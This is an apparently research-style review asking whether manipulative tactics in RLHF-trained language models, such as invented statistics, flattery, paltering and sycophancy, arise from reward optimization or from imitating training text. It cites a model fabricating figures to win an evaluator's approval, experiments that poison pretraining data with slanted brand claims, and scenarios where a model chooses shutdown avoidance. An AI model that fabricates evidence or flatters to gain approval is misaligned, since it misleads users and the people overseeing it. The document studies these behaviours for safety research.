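# Optimization pressure versus imitation as explanations for manipulative tactics in RLHF-trained language models

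## The two explanations and the training stages they refer to

Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment (a token). Developers first train them on very large amounts of text and then adjust them to serve as assistants. A common method for the second step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score highly on a reward derived from human judgments. The resulting assistants sometimes persuade people of false things by citing studies that do not exist, mentioning only the facts that favour one side, or flattering the person asking. One of the two main explanations is that training rewards whatever convinces or pleases the people who judge the answers. The other is that the models reproduce rhetoric that people already use, especially online.

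Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, give an example that both explanations could account for. Their model read a passage on open-access publishing, which makes journal articles free to read, and had to choose between two answers about what redirecting funds towards such journals would do. The right answer was that it could improve the publications overall. The model answered instead that publishers would end up with more money, and supported this with what looked like quotations from economic research, including a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy and $16 billion for the American one. Wen and colleagues classify these statistics as fabricated, and gains to a national economy are also weak evidence about publishers' income. The evaluator, who had three minutes and could consult the passage, still wrote "Agree!" and gave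 the statistics as a reason.

Before RLHF, the same model had picked the same wrong option with a vaguer argument and no figures, which suggests that the reward led it to invent the statistics. But Wen and colleagues also report that the model already tended to fabricate evidence before RLHF. Those earlier fabrications were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and evaluators found the later ones more convincing. The earlier version had also learned from more than web text, because the researchers had fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, to imitate answers and arguments from a previous study of debate. The invented statistics could therefore come partly from the web text, those arguments or the reward, and telling these apart requires examining what the model learns at each stage of training.

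### The stages and their signals

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every training stage of one family of models, built at the Allen Institute for AI, whose data and intermediate versions (checkpoints) are public. Like other families, it starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token in a stretch of text and the token that actually follows serves as the training signal. Olmo 3's pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from crawled sources. The signal doesn't mark whether a sentence is true or fair, so a good prediction of a misleading advertisement counts as much as a good prediction of a textbook.

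Mid-training comes next. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) gives a working definition of it as any phase between pretraining and the later, narrower training that uses more specialized data, often including code, mathematics and text formatted as instructions. The training signal is the same as in pretraining. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, followed by another 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents, depending on the size of the model. The developers deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning in the data. The Olmo 3 base model, which is the model before any training as an assistant, has therefore already been trained on a good deal of assistant-style text, so it should not be treated as a sample of what the web alone teaches.

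Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) still works by next-token prediction, but on example prompts and answers that the developers have chosen. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the model often learns to predict only the answers, not the prompts. He reports that OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 used roughly 10,000 examples, written mainly by people, while Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, drawn mostly from other models such as GPT-4o. Olmo 3 used 2.1 million, according to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses its recipe.

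Preference optimization trains a model on comparisons between answers. Its classic form, RLHF, uses a reward model, which is a language model modified to output a single score for a prompt and an answer. Developers train the reward model on pairs of answers in which a judge preferred one to the other. The difference between the two scores determines the predicted probability that a judge would prefer the first answer, with a one-point lead corresponding to about 73 percent. The assistant then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The reward model predicts judges' preferences without looking anything up, so if judges tend to trust answers that contain figures, a reward model that predicts them well will score those answers highly.

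Without a constraint, optimizing against the reward model can produce text that scores well but reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty from the reward, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty grows when the model assigns high probability to text that was unlikely under the starting model. A weight, β, sets the penalty's strength. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point but leaves the optimizer less freedom to increase reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) says the constraint keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and prevents it from collapsing into a few high-scoring answers.

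The same paper introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Olmo 3 uses DPO with about 150,000 pairs. The preferences in such data can reflect human judgment only indirectly. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), one part of the Olmo 3 preference data relies on a GPT model as judge, and another pairs the outputs of two different models.

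The last stage in many training recipes is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right or whether code passes its tests. Persuasive wording should not increase the reward from such a check. But a stage labeled RLVR may also include tasks that a program can't check. For example, the reinforcement learning data for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 also covers general conversation.

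### What counts as a manipulative tactic

Here, a manipulative tactic means a way of winning belief or approval that works whether or not the claim is true. Honest persuasion relies on evidence and reasons that the listener can check and that would be harder to produce if the claim were false. A manipulative tactic also differs from a plain error, which need not help to win anyone over. In the open-access example, choosing the wrong option was an error, and supporting it with made-up statistics was a manipulative tactic.

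Many definitions of manipulation also require a purpose. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, reserves the word for influence that deliberately circumvents or degrades a person's capacity to reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. Philosophers still disagree about how to define it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the main theories into those that stress bypassing reason, trickery and pressure, alongside a minority view that no definition will cover every case. It is better to leave intent out when asking where manipulative tactics come from. A model could learn to invent statistics by copying or through reward without intending anything, and a definition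 that required intent would exclude such cases before anyone examined them.

Because the definition above leaves out intent, it includes some borderline cases in which the speaker may mean no harm. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, considers a speaker who believes a claim, has good grounds for it, and withholds a true fact for fear that it would mislead the listener. The definition counts this silence as a tactic because it would work just as well if the claim were false.

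Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, propose a way to tell honest mistakes from indifference to truth. They estimate the probability that a model assigns to a statement, record whether the model asserts it, and correlate the two over many statements. Their index is one minus the absolute value of that correlation. It is near one for a model that asserts things regardless of its estimates, and near zero for a model that is sincerely mistaken, because that model's assertions follow its estimates even where the estimates are wrong. A consistent liar would also score near zero, but with a negative correlation, so the sign also needs checking.

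The tactics in the table below recur throughout the research. Several definitions follow Liang and colleagues. The definition of paltering follows Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017). *Artful Paltering* distinguishes it from lying, which uses false statements, and from passively leaving something out. The examples imagine an assistant recommending a risky investment fund to someone saving for retirement.

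| Tactic | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence | Inventing a source, quotation or figure | "A study of 4,000 savers found that the fund never lost money." (There is no such study.) |
| Cherry-picking | Selecting only the evidence that favours the claim | Quoting the fund's three best years out of twenty |
| Paltering | Using true statements to create a false impression | "Historically, the fund has shown strong returns," with no word about the risk |
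| Empty rhetoric | Fluent language without substance | "This fund unites heritage, vision and ambition." |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement | "Many experts say it may suit some savers." |
| Flattery | Praise that makes agreement pleasant | "You clearly understand markets better than most people." |
| Straw man | Attacking a position that nobody took | "Critics of the fund think that no one should ever invest." |

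The categories overlap; cherry-picking, for example, is often a form of paltering. Flattery is one kind of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. The accounts that follow address how often a model uses a tactic, which is separate from how well the tactic works. In experiments with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour.

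### Three accounts of where the tactics come from

According to the optimization account, manipulative tactics appear because training rewards outputs that convince or please evaluators. Suppose researchers train two copies of one SFT model, the first on evaluators' approval and the second on correctness alone. The first should use a given manipulative tactic more than the second, and the difference should widen as a smaller β allows stronger optimization. If both copies use the tactic equally often, or if it was already as common after SFT as it is in the finished assistant, the account does not explain that tactic.

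Under the imitation account, manipulative tactics come from the training text. A model writes "many experts say" because the writers it learned from did so in similar places. If so, the tactic should appear before any training with rewards, occur more often if it is more common in the text, and decline when developers filter it out of the text. A rare tactic that becomes common only when the model is rewarded for approval would count against this account.

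Models can produce such rhetoric on request. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) asked three assistants to write propaganda articles. Their detector, trained largely on labelled news articles, classified 99 percent of the output of GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3 as propaganda, and 77 percent of that of Llama 3.1. The techniques included name-calling and appeals to fear. These were fully trained assistants following an instruction, so the result shows that models can use these techniques but doesn't explain why a model would use them unasked.

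The selection account combines the two explanations: imitation supplies a range of tactics, and reward raises the frequency of those that increase reward. Testing it requires measuring each tactic's base rate, which is how often the tactic appears before the training stage under study, and its reward gap, which is the average difference in reward between answers that use the tactic and comparable answers that do not. Tactics with a large positive gap should become more frequent, and those with a negative gap should become less frequent, however common they are on the web. The account would be doubtful if tactics without a reward gap spread just as much, or if a tactic that the starting model practically never produced became routine. It is useful only if researchers measure the gap independently, because inferring the gap from a tactic's spread would make the account fit any outcome.

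Lambert defends a broader version of this idea. His "elicitation theory" holds that later training mostly amplifies behaviour already in the base model. He adds that the theory probably applies only to lighter training recipes, not to frontier models trained with very large amounts of reinforcement learning. The selection account may have the same limit, because with enough optimization a model could assemble tactics that were extremely rare in its training text.

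### Copying from the web and copying from demonstrations

"Imitation" covers two distinct processes. In pretraining, a model learns from text that people mostly wrote for other people to read, such as advertisements, opinion columns and forum arguments. In SFT, it learns from demonstrations, which are answers that developers selected to show how an assistant should reply. The demonstrations are far fewer, but they teach the assistant's manner directly. If they open with praise for the question, the model will learn to do so too, even if forum users don't.

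Demonstrations also make the two main explanations harder to separate, because many now come from other assistants that went through preference optimization themselves. A student model that picks up flattery from GPT-4o's answers is imitating, but GPT-4o may have learned the flattery from a reward. In some recipes from 2026, developers train separate specialist models, partly by reinforcement learning, and then train a single final model to match them. Lambert calls this last step multi-teacher on-policy distillation. A jump in sycophancy at an imitation stage therefore shows where the student acquired the habit, but not how the habit originated.

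### Why the answer matters

Each explanation suggests a different fix. If manipulative tactics come mainly from web text, developers need to filter or rebalance the pretraining data, which means repeating the longest part of training. The first 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model took roughly 56 days, about 47 of which went to the stages up to the end of base training. If the tactics come from demonstrations, developers can rewrite or remove the offending examples and repeat a much shorter stage. If they come from the reward, cleaner text will not help for long, and developers should instead give evaluators more information and time, or use rewards that depend on correctness.

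The answer also affects who bears responsibility. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that attributing sycophancy to preference training tends to blame users' tastes. Based on measurements at successive training stages, they argue that more of the blame lies with developers' choices of data, and that remedies aimed only at the preference stage may not be enough. There may not be a single answer, however. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that two sycophantic behaviours had different origins. One of them, dropping a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent from base models.

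The training stage that produced a habit does not completely determine how to fix it, either. Jose and colleagues sharply reduced Llama 3.1's output of propaganda by further fine-tuning, without changing its pretraining text. Later training can suppress a habit learned earlier, but whether the suppression lasts depends on what the next round of training rewards.

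## How models could copy manipulative rhetoric from human text

### From prediction to habit

The imitation account relies only on the pretraining objective. For each token, training penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that 30 percent of the health claims in advertisements for food supplements continue with "studies show" and no reference. If the model gives that continuation a probability p, its average penalty over many such claims is −0.3 log p − 0.7 log(1 − p). With natural logarithms, this is 0.76 if p is 10 percent, 0.79 if p is 60 percent, and lowest, at 0.61, if p is 30 percent. The model therefore minimizes its penalty by matching the frequency in the text. When it writes supplement advertisements by sampling from its probabilities, about 30 percent of the health claims continue with "studies show"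 and no reference.

No model can store a separate frequency for every possible sentence, so it has to generalize, and a habit learned from supplement advertisements will carry over to products the model never read about. Generalization also explains how copying could produce fabricated evidence that no human ever wrote. Most people who cite a study, with a year and a percentage, have a real study in mind. The model learns where such citations are likely to appear, and if it hasn't retained a suitable study, it can still write one with a plausible name and figure. Invented sources could therefore be more common in a model's output than in its training text, even if no reward ever favoured them.

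Which habit appears depends on the preceding text. A prompt is evidence about what kind of document the model is continuing. The probability of a tactic is in effect its average frequency across the possible kinds, weighted by how likely each kind is. For example, a model will support the same claim about a supplement with "studies show" on a sales page and with a numbered reference in a medical review. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, found a similar dependence on context when five assistants answered questions based on posts from four Reddit forums. Encouragement appeared in 53.1 percent of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6 percent of replies overall. Appeals to logic were most common, at 82 percent, in replies to people who wanted something explained simply. This pattern fits the imitation account, but it does not show that pretraining produced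 the tactics, because the assistants had been through every stage of training.

If models only copy human text, a tactic should appear about as often in their answers as in human answers written in the same circumstances. Sampling temperature and answer length complicate this comparison. Developers often sample at a temperature below 1, which makes likely choices even likelier. When there are two possible continuations, a temperature of 0.6 raises a probability of 70 percent to 80 percent and lowers a probability of 22 percent to 11 percent. Longer answers also have more chances to include a tactic. If one sentence in five contains it, a five-sentence comment has a 67 percent chance of including it at least once, and a twenty-sentence answer has a 99 percent chance. A study that counts answers containing the tactic will therefore find it more often in a long-winded model than in people, even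 if both use it at the same rate per sentence.

### Imitative falsehoods

The older argument that models copy human text concerns false claims rather than rhetoric. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) defined an imitative falsehood as a false answer that has a high likelihood on the model's training distribution. They wrote 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a popular misconception, and tested GPT-3 and other models of the time on them. The largest GPT-3, given a prompt that encouraged helpful answers, did best and was truthful on 58 percent of the questions. A human participant with internet access was truthful on 94 percent of a sample of 250.

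Larger models were generally less truthful. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model explained what a mirror is, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. In another family, GPT-Neo/J, the largest model was 17 percent less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. The imitation account predicts this trend because larger models fit their training text better. They should therefore make fewer mistakes that come from learning the text badly, but more of the mistakes that are common in it.

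Lin and colleagues acknowledged that their questions might exploit some quirk of GPT-3, because they had selected 437 of them by discarding those that GPT-3 reliably answered correctly. To check, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form, and on these versions larger models did better than smaller ones. Paraphrasing the original questions barely changed the scores. The GPT-Neo/J models, which were not used to select the questions, showed the same trend as GPT-3. These checks make a quirk of wording unlikely, but Lin and colleagues conceded that subtler weaknesses involving meaning were harder to rule out. Their evidence also comes from the models' behavior, which is less direct than counting the false claims in the training text.

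Models released soon afterwards scored better, though still well below the human participant. They included InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human feedback, and WebGPT, which could also search the web. Later training can evidently reduce habits that a model has copied, as well as create new ones.

Imitative falsehoods show that models pick up popular errors, but they don't show that models pick up manipulative tactics. The answer about the mirror, for example, contains no invented source or flattery.

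### Tactics on request and tactics unasked

The propaganda experiment by Jose and colleagues is more directly about rhetoric. Besides classifying whole articles, they counted five techniques in propaganda written by models and by people. All three models used more loaded language, exaggeration or minimization, and flag-waving (playing on national or group feeling) than the human writers. GPT-4o also appealed to fear about four times as often as they did. But GPT-4o used name-calling only about as often as the human writers, Mistral Small 3 about half as often, and Llama 3.1 about a third as often.

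The models can clearly produce these techniques, but they use them in different proportions from the human articles. Sampling may explain some of the difference, because Jose and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, which strongly favours a model's most probable words. Safety training might also have made the models less likely to insult people, though the experiment did not test this.

A model won't necessarily use these techniques unasked, because the request is part of the context that shapes its output. It may give name-calling a high probability after an instruction to write propaganda and a negligible one after a question about pensions. In Jose and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 averaged 24.1 instances of the five techniques per article when the prompt asked for propaganda, and between two and three when it asked for an ordinary article. GPT-4o used the techniques the most of any model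 tested when asked for propaganda, but the least in ordinary articles, where it averaged 1.2. The classifier still labelled 14.4 percent of Llama 3.1's ordinary articles and 24.5 percent of Mistral's as propaganda, but none of GPT-4o's. The detector also counted some innocent phrases in ordinary articles. For example, it could label a prayer for "our state" after an earthquake as flag-waving.

Akbulut and colleagues found a similar gap in conversations between Gemini 3 Pro and human participants. Manipulative cues appeared in 30.3 percent of the model's responses when the researchers told it to use them, and in 8.8 percent when they gave it only a hidden goal to advance. The lower rate still doesn't measure unprompted behaviour, because the model had to persuade someone. But the researchers also told the model not to deceive the participant in that condition, which may have lowered the rate.

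### Models and people answering the same posts

A better test of copying is to leave persuasion out of the prompt and compare the model's answer with what people wrote in reply to the same question. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 11 models. It used 3,027 requests for personal advice, with human answers from earlier studies, and posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was in the wrong. For 2,000 posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, the human baseline was the comment with the most votes.

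GPT-4o then labelled each answer for three behaviours: validating the poster's emotions, giving indirect advice ("you might want to try"), and accepting the poster's framing of the problem. Its labels agreed with the majority of three human annotators at least 83 percent of the time. The table gives the percentage of answers with each behaviour for people and for the average of the 11 models.

| Posts | Emotional validation | Indirect advice | Accepted framing |
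|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 22 / 72 | 21 / 84 | 60 / 88 |
| Forum judged the poster at fault | 7 / 57 | 8 / 65 | 47 / 81 |
| Forum judged the poster not at fault | 25 / 69 | 10 / 53 | 83 / 92 |

Not all of this is sycophancy in the sense of sacrificing accuracy or judgment, since a kind word to someone in distress may sacrifice neither. The at-fault posts seem to be stronger evidence, because there the models comforted people whom the forum had condemned. But the human answers to those posts were almost certain to be harsh, because each was the comment readers liked best on a post they had condemned. The last row is a useful check because it covers posts where the forum sided with the poster. Even there, people offered emotional validation only a quarter of the time, while every model did so in more than half of its answers.

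Cheng and colleagues also rewrote posts in which the poster was not at fault so that the other party told the story. In 48 percent of cases, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong. There is no comparable figure for people. Cheng and colleagues assume that people would side with only one party, but forum readers who saw only the rewritten version might also have sympathized with its narrator.

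Poungpeth and colleagues made a broader comparison, between 372 highly rated Reddit comments and 7,657 replies from models. At least one persuasive technique appeared in 63.4 percent of the comments and 99.96 percent of the replies. That gap is weak evidence, because the replies tended to be long and the 40 techniques include honest ones such as appeals to logic. The mix of techniques is more informative. Appeals to logic appeared in 68.9 percent of the replies and 22.6 percent of the comments, but the comments contained more appeals to negative emotion and more personal testimony from non-experts. Length alone would have made every technique more common in the models' replies, so it can't explain why people used some techniques more.

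### Could the models be copying someone else?

A model that flatters more than forum users do isn't simply copying their average answer. If it were, it would offer validation in response to about 22 percent of the advice requests, but the models did so for 72 percent. Sampling doesn't explain the gap either, because Cheng and colleagues ran the open models at a temperature of 0.6, which should make a minority habit rarer. Longer answers leave more room for a sympathetic phrase, but forum users don't write at that length, so the length needs explaining too.

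The models also differ greatly from one another. On the at-fault posts, Gemini 1.5 Flash validated the poster 6 percent of the time, nearly the human rate, and GPT-4o 83 percent. Training corpora commonly include Reddit, so if forum answers alone determined the rate, one would expect the models to be much closer together.

This rules out copying the average forum user, but the assistant might instead have copied the manner of customer service or therapy, where warmth is part of the job. Suppose that counselling-style text offers validation 95 percent of the time, and forum answers 22 percent. To reach 72 percent under the weighted average described earlier, the model would have to treat roughly two out of three requests for advice as counselling sessions. That is quite possible for a model that has learned to continue a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant, but much less likely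 for one that is continuing a Reddit thread.

In one attempt to reduce sycophancy, Cheng and colleagues rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the prompt no longer described the user's own problem. On average, the models had offered validation more often than humans by 50 percentage points on both the advice requests and the at-fault posts. This gap fell to 40 points on the advice requests and 38 on the at-fault posts. The result does not favour either explanation, because a manner copied from therapists and a habit of pleasing the user learned from a reward should both fade when the problem is not the user's own. The drop may not have been larger because many answers still addressed the reader as "you".

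Cheng and colleagues see a hint of pretraining's influence in another pattern. People on the forum were more likely to affirm posts that mentioned a boyfriend or husband than posts that mentioned a girlfriend or wife, and some of the models showed the same skew, mostly by 3 to 10 percentage points. These models may have copied the bias from Reddit, but that does little to explain why they affirm so many posters, since they could have acquired their overall level of flattery elsewhere.

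The appeal to another register is hard to disprove, because the web contains text in almost every style and a defender of the imitation account can always find some that is as flattering as the model. To make the claim testable, researchers would have to name the register in advance, measure how often the tactic occurs in it, and check whether a base model adopts that register when the prompt sets up an assistant. They would also have to explain what led the assistant to use it. The explanation is still imitation if demonstrations did, though of text that developers selected, but it is the selection account if a reward did.

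### Experiments that change the pretraining text

Comparing outputs with human text can only show a resemblance. Training models on different text and seeing whether their behaviour differs gives stronger evidence. Two 2026 studies did this, though neither targeted manipulative rhetoric.

*Alignment Pretraining* tested whether writing about AI shapes how models act when a prompt tells them that they are an AI. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, and varied only the text about AI. For one model, they used a blocklist to remove documents that discussed AI, which affected about 9 percent of the pretraining data. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, that showed AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's. They gave each base model short scenarios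 with two options, one of which was misaligned, meaning it served the AI's own ends (such as avoiding shutdown) against the wishes of the people responsible for it.

The model trained on unaltered text chose the misaligned option 45 percent of the time. Filtering reduced this to 31 percent, the documents about badly behaved AI raised it to 51 percent, and those about well-behaved AI cut it to 9 percent. On a second set of scenarios, for which the researchers had written no documents, filtering and the documents about well-behaved AI again had large effects, but those about badly behaved AI had none. Some of the improvement survived SFT and DPO. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on unaltered text.

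This is the best evidence so far that pretraining text can shape a disposition that outlasts later training. It bears only indirectly on manipulative tactics. The scenarios covered deception and sycophancy, among other subjects, but the models chose between two written options and did not have to persuade anyone. Each condition had only one training run because resources were limited, so some of the smaller differences may be chance.

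*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 0.13 percent of attempts to plant slanted claims in website comment sections would end up in a training corpus. The same share of all web documents would outnumber all of Wikipedia in the corpus they examined. To test the effect of such text, the researchers trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web data mixed with short exchanges that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a new statement favouring the promoted brand than to the same statement with the names swapped.

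Without planted text, the largest base model preferred the promoted brand 52.5 percent of the time, close to chance. The figure rose to 71.5 percent when planted text made up 0.1 percent of the training tokens, and to 63.7 percent when it made up 0.001 percent. SFT on clean data then removed most of the effect, leaving the largest model 2.6 points above its counterpart trained without planted text at the 0.1 percent level. The smallest model kept more of the effect, 7.4 of its original 18.6 points.

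The two studies therefore give conflicting evidence about how well such influences survive. Scale may explain the difference, since *Alignment Pretraining* used larger models and about a hundred times as much planted text. The type of influence may also matter, because a general picture of how an AI behaves is relevant to far more prompts than a preference for one car maker. Nobody has shown whether a rhetorical habit is more like the general picture or the preference.

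The exchanges that Graf and colleagues planted are full of unsupported appeals to evidence, such as unnamed studies that favour Pfizer and a supposed consensus among pilots for Boeing. But they scored only the choice of brand, and both versions of the exchanges use the same rhetoric with the names swapped. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether the models became more inclined to write "studies show" about other subjects.

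Neither study removed manipulative rhetoric from a corpus to see whether the tactics disappeared, which would be the most direct test of the imitation account. Rhetoric would be harder to remove than a topic, because a blocklist can find documents that mention robots, but "studies show" introduces honest claims as well as empty ones, and automatic detectors like the one Jose and colleagues built make mistakes on ordinary news. Removal could also have unexpected effects. In *Alignment Pretraining*, after SFT and DPO, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI chose the misaligned option less often than the model trained on unaltered text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to a behaviour may make it easier for later training to suppress. If the same holds for rhetoric, a model exposed to little manipulation in pretraining might be harder to train out of it later, so the experiment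 would also have to test the models after later training.

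## How optimizing a reward changes the frequency of a tactic

### Correctness, judgment and reward

Preference optimization changes how often a model uses the tactics it has learned from text. Whether a tactic becomes more or less frequent depends on the reward, which is only loosely tied to whether an answer is correct. The reward is the reward model's prediction of whether a person would approve of the answer, given the time and information they have. The training algorithm uses only this prediction, not the person's actual judgment or the answer's correctness.

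Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. Judges approve 45 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. The assistant then starts adding an invented statistic to every answer without changing its conclusions. The judges have no time to look up the source, and now approve 48 of the right answers and 32 of the wrong ones. Approvals have risen from 65 to 80, although the assistant still gets only 50 questions right. The false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that judges approve, has risen from 40 to 64 percent. A reward model trained on these judgments will learn to score statistics highly.

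The reward can also diverge from human judgment. A reward model that has learned to give higher scores to answers with figures may do so even where any reader would find the figures irrelevant. Raters have measurable biases, but their effect on the assistant depends on the strength of the optimization and on how often the assistant used the tactic before training.

### What the optimizer aims for

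RLHF looks for the model π that maximizes the average reward minus the KL penalty:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

In this expression, x is the prompt, y is the answer, r(x, y) is the reward, and π₀ is the starting model, usually the one that came out of SFT. The KL term is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over answers drawn from π. If the reward is fixed, the best possible solution is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

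The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all answers, Z(x), gives the solution's probabilities, π\*. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β log(π\*/π₀) + β log Z, and substituting this into the objective gives β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero if π equals π\* and negative otherwise, so π\* maximizes the objective.

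Each answer's new probability is therefore proportional to its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. One extra point of reward multiplies an answer's probability, relative to the others, by e^(1/β). β is hard to interpret without the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

Algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard choice for RLHF, only approximate the ideal solution, using a network of limited size and a limited number of sampled answers.

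### A tactic with a constant reward gap

Sort the possible answers to a prompt into those that use a tactic and those that don't. Let p be the base rate. Assume for now that every answer without the tactic has the same reward, a, and that every answer with it has the reward a + gap. After optimization, the odds of seeing the tactic are

p · exp((a + gap)/β) / ((1 − p) · exp(a/β)) = p/(1 − p) · exp(gap/β)

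Taking logarithms gives a simple rule:

new log-odds = old log-odds + gap/β

The table applies the rule to a tactic with a reward gap of 1, which means judges prefer it 73 percent of the time. Optimization gets stronger from left to right.

| Base rate | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 7% | 36% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 5% | 96% |
| One in a million | 0.0007% | 0.005% | 2% |

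With β at 0.25, the reward multiplies the odds by about 55 in every row. A tactic that appeared in 1 percent of answers rises to 36 percent, but one that appeared in one answer in a million rises only to about one in 18,000. Two tactics that judges like equally well can therefore differ greatly in frequency because the model copied one more often than the other. A tactic that judges dislike becomes rarer by the same rule. With a gap of −1, the 1 percent tactic would fall to about 0.02 percent.

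However, rarity offers less protection than this column suggests. For a tactic with a gap of 1 to reach half of all answers, β must fall to about 0.22 if the tactic starts at 1 percent, and to about 0.07 if it starts at one in a million. The optimization only has to be three times as strong for a tactic that is 10,000 times rarer, because the rule uses the logarithm of the base rate.

Developers can also use a reward model without further training. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers and the user sees the one the reward model scores highest. If 1 percent of answers contain a tactic and those answers always score higher than the rest, the user sees the tactic whenever at least one of the N answers contains it. For 16 answers, the chance is 1 − 0.99^16, or about 15 percent, and a larger reward gap would not increase it. Best-of-N can multiply a tactic's frequency by at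 most N, so best-of-16 would leave a one-in-a-million tactic below 0.002 percent.

### When the reward gap varies

Real tactics don't add the same amount of reward to every answer, since an invented statistic may help a weak argument and hurt a good one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives what happens without assuming a constant gap. The paper is about agreement with a user's false belief, but its central results hold for any feature of an answer. Its β measures the strength of optimization and equals 1/β in this report's notation, which the formulas below use.

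Let g be 1 for an answer with the tactic and 0 for an answer without it. The change in the tactic's frequency is then exactly

Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

where the covariance is over answers from the starting model. It is positive if answers with the tactic tend to have a higher value of exp(r/β). One can also write the change as p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z, where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) among answers with and without the tactic. The tactic spreads if m₁ is larger than m₀.

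When optimization is weak, meaning that β is large, the exponential is nearly a straight line and the change is approximately p(1 − p) · gap/β, so only the average rewards of the two groups matter. For a 1 percent tactic with a gap of 1 and a β of 10, the approximation gives an increase of 0.099 percentage points, and the true increase is 0.104. The approximation is inaccurate under strong optimization. With β at 0.25, it gives an increase of 4 points, but the true increase is more than 34.

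Optimization can make a tactic rarer even if answers that use it earn a higher reward on average. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which this happens because a few answers without the tactic score much higher. Suppose that every answer with the tactic scores 1, while 99 percent of the honest answers score 0 and the remaining 1 percent score 3. The tactic's average reward is then 0.97 points higher. From a base rate of 1 percent, the tactic rises to 2.3 percent if β is 1 and to 1.5 percent if β is 0.5, but it drops to 0.03 percent if β is 0.25. A lower β means stronger optimization, which gives nearly all the weight to the best-scoring answers, and here those are honest. A tactic that usually scores badly can likewise become more common if it occasionally scores very high. To test the selection account under strong optimization, researchers would have to compare the highest-scoring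 answers in each group as well as the averages.

Shapira and colleagues add that amplification nearly disappears if the starting model is confident in what it knows, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. This holds for weak optimization, but the table above shows that strong optimization can raise a tactic's frequency from 0.1 percent to nearly 100 percent.

The reward gap between answers with a tactic and answers without it comes from judges' comparisons of one kind with the other. If the reward model fits the judges' preferences perfectly, the average gap equals the average log-odds with which judges prefer the answer that has the tactic. A tactic can therefore win most comparisons and still have a negative average gap. For example, if 95 percent of flattering answers beat a plain answer 60 percent of the time, and the other 5 percent are so fawning that they win only once in 10,000 comparisons,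 flattery wins 57 percent of all comparisons. Its average reward gap is still about −0.08, because the rare, lopsided defeats greatly lower the average log-odds.

### Measured gaps and a proposed correction

To find out how common positive gaps are, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions with a cue from the user, typically a wrong guess or a challenge to the assistant's previous answer. They generated 128 replies to each prompt, half with instructions to support the user and half with instructions to be accurate. Three open reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the replies. The supportive replies had the higher average score on about 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. On the rest, correcting the user scored higher.

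Some of this gap may come from style, since the instruction to support the user could have made the replies warmer or more assertive, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or tone. The replies were also written under instruction, so they may differ from the agreement a model would offer without being told to.

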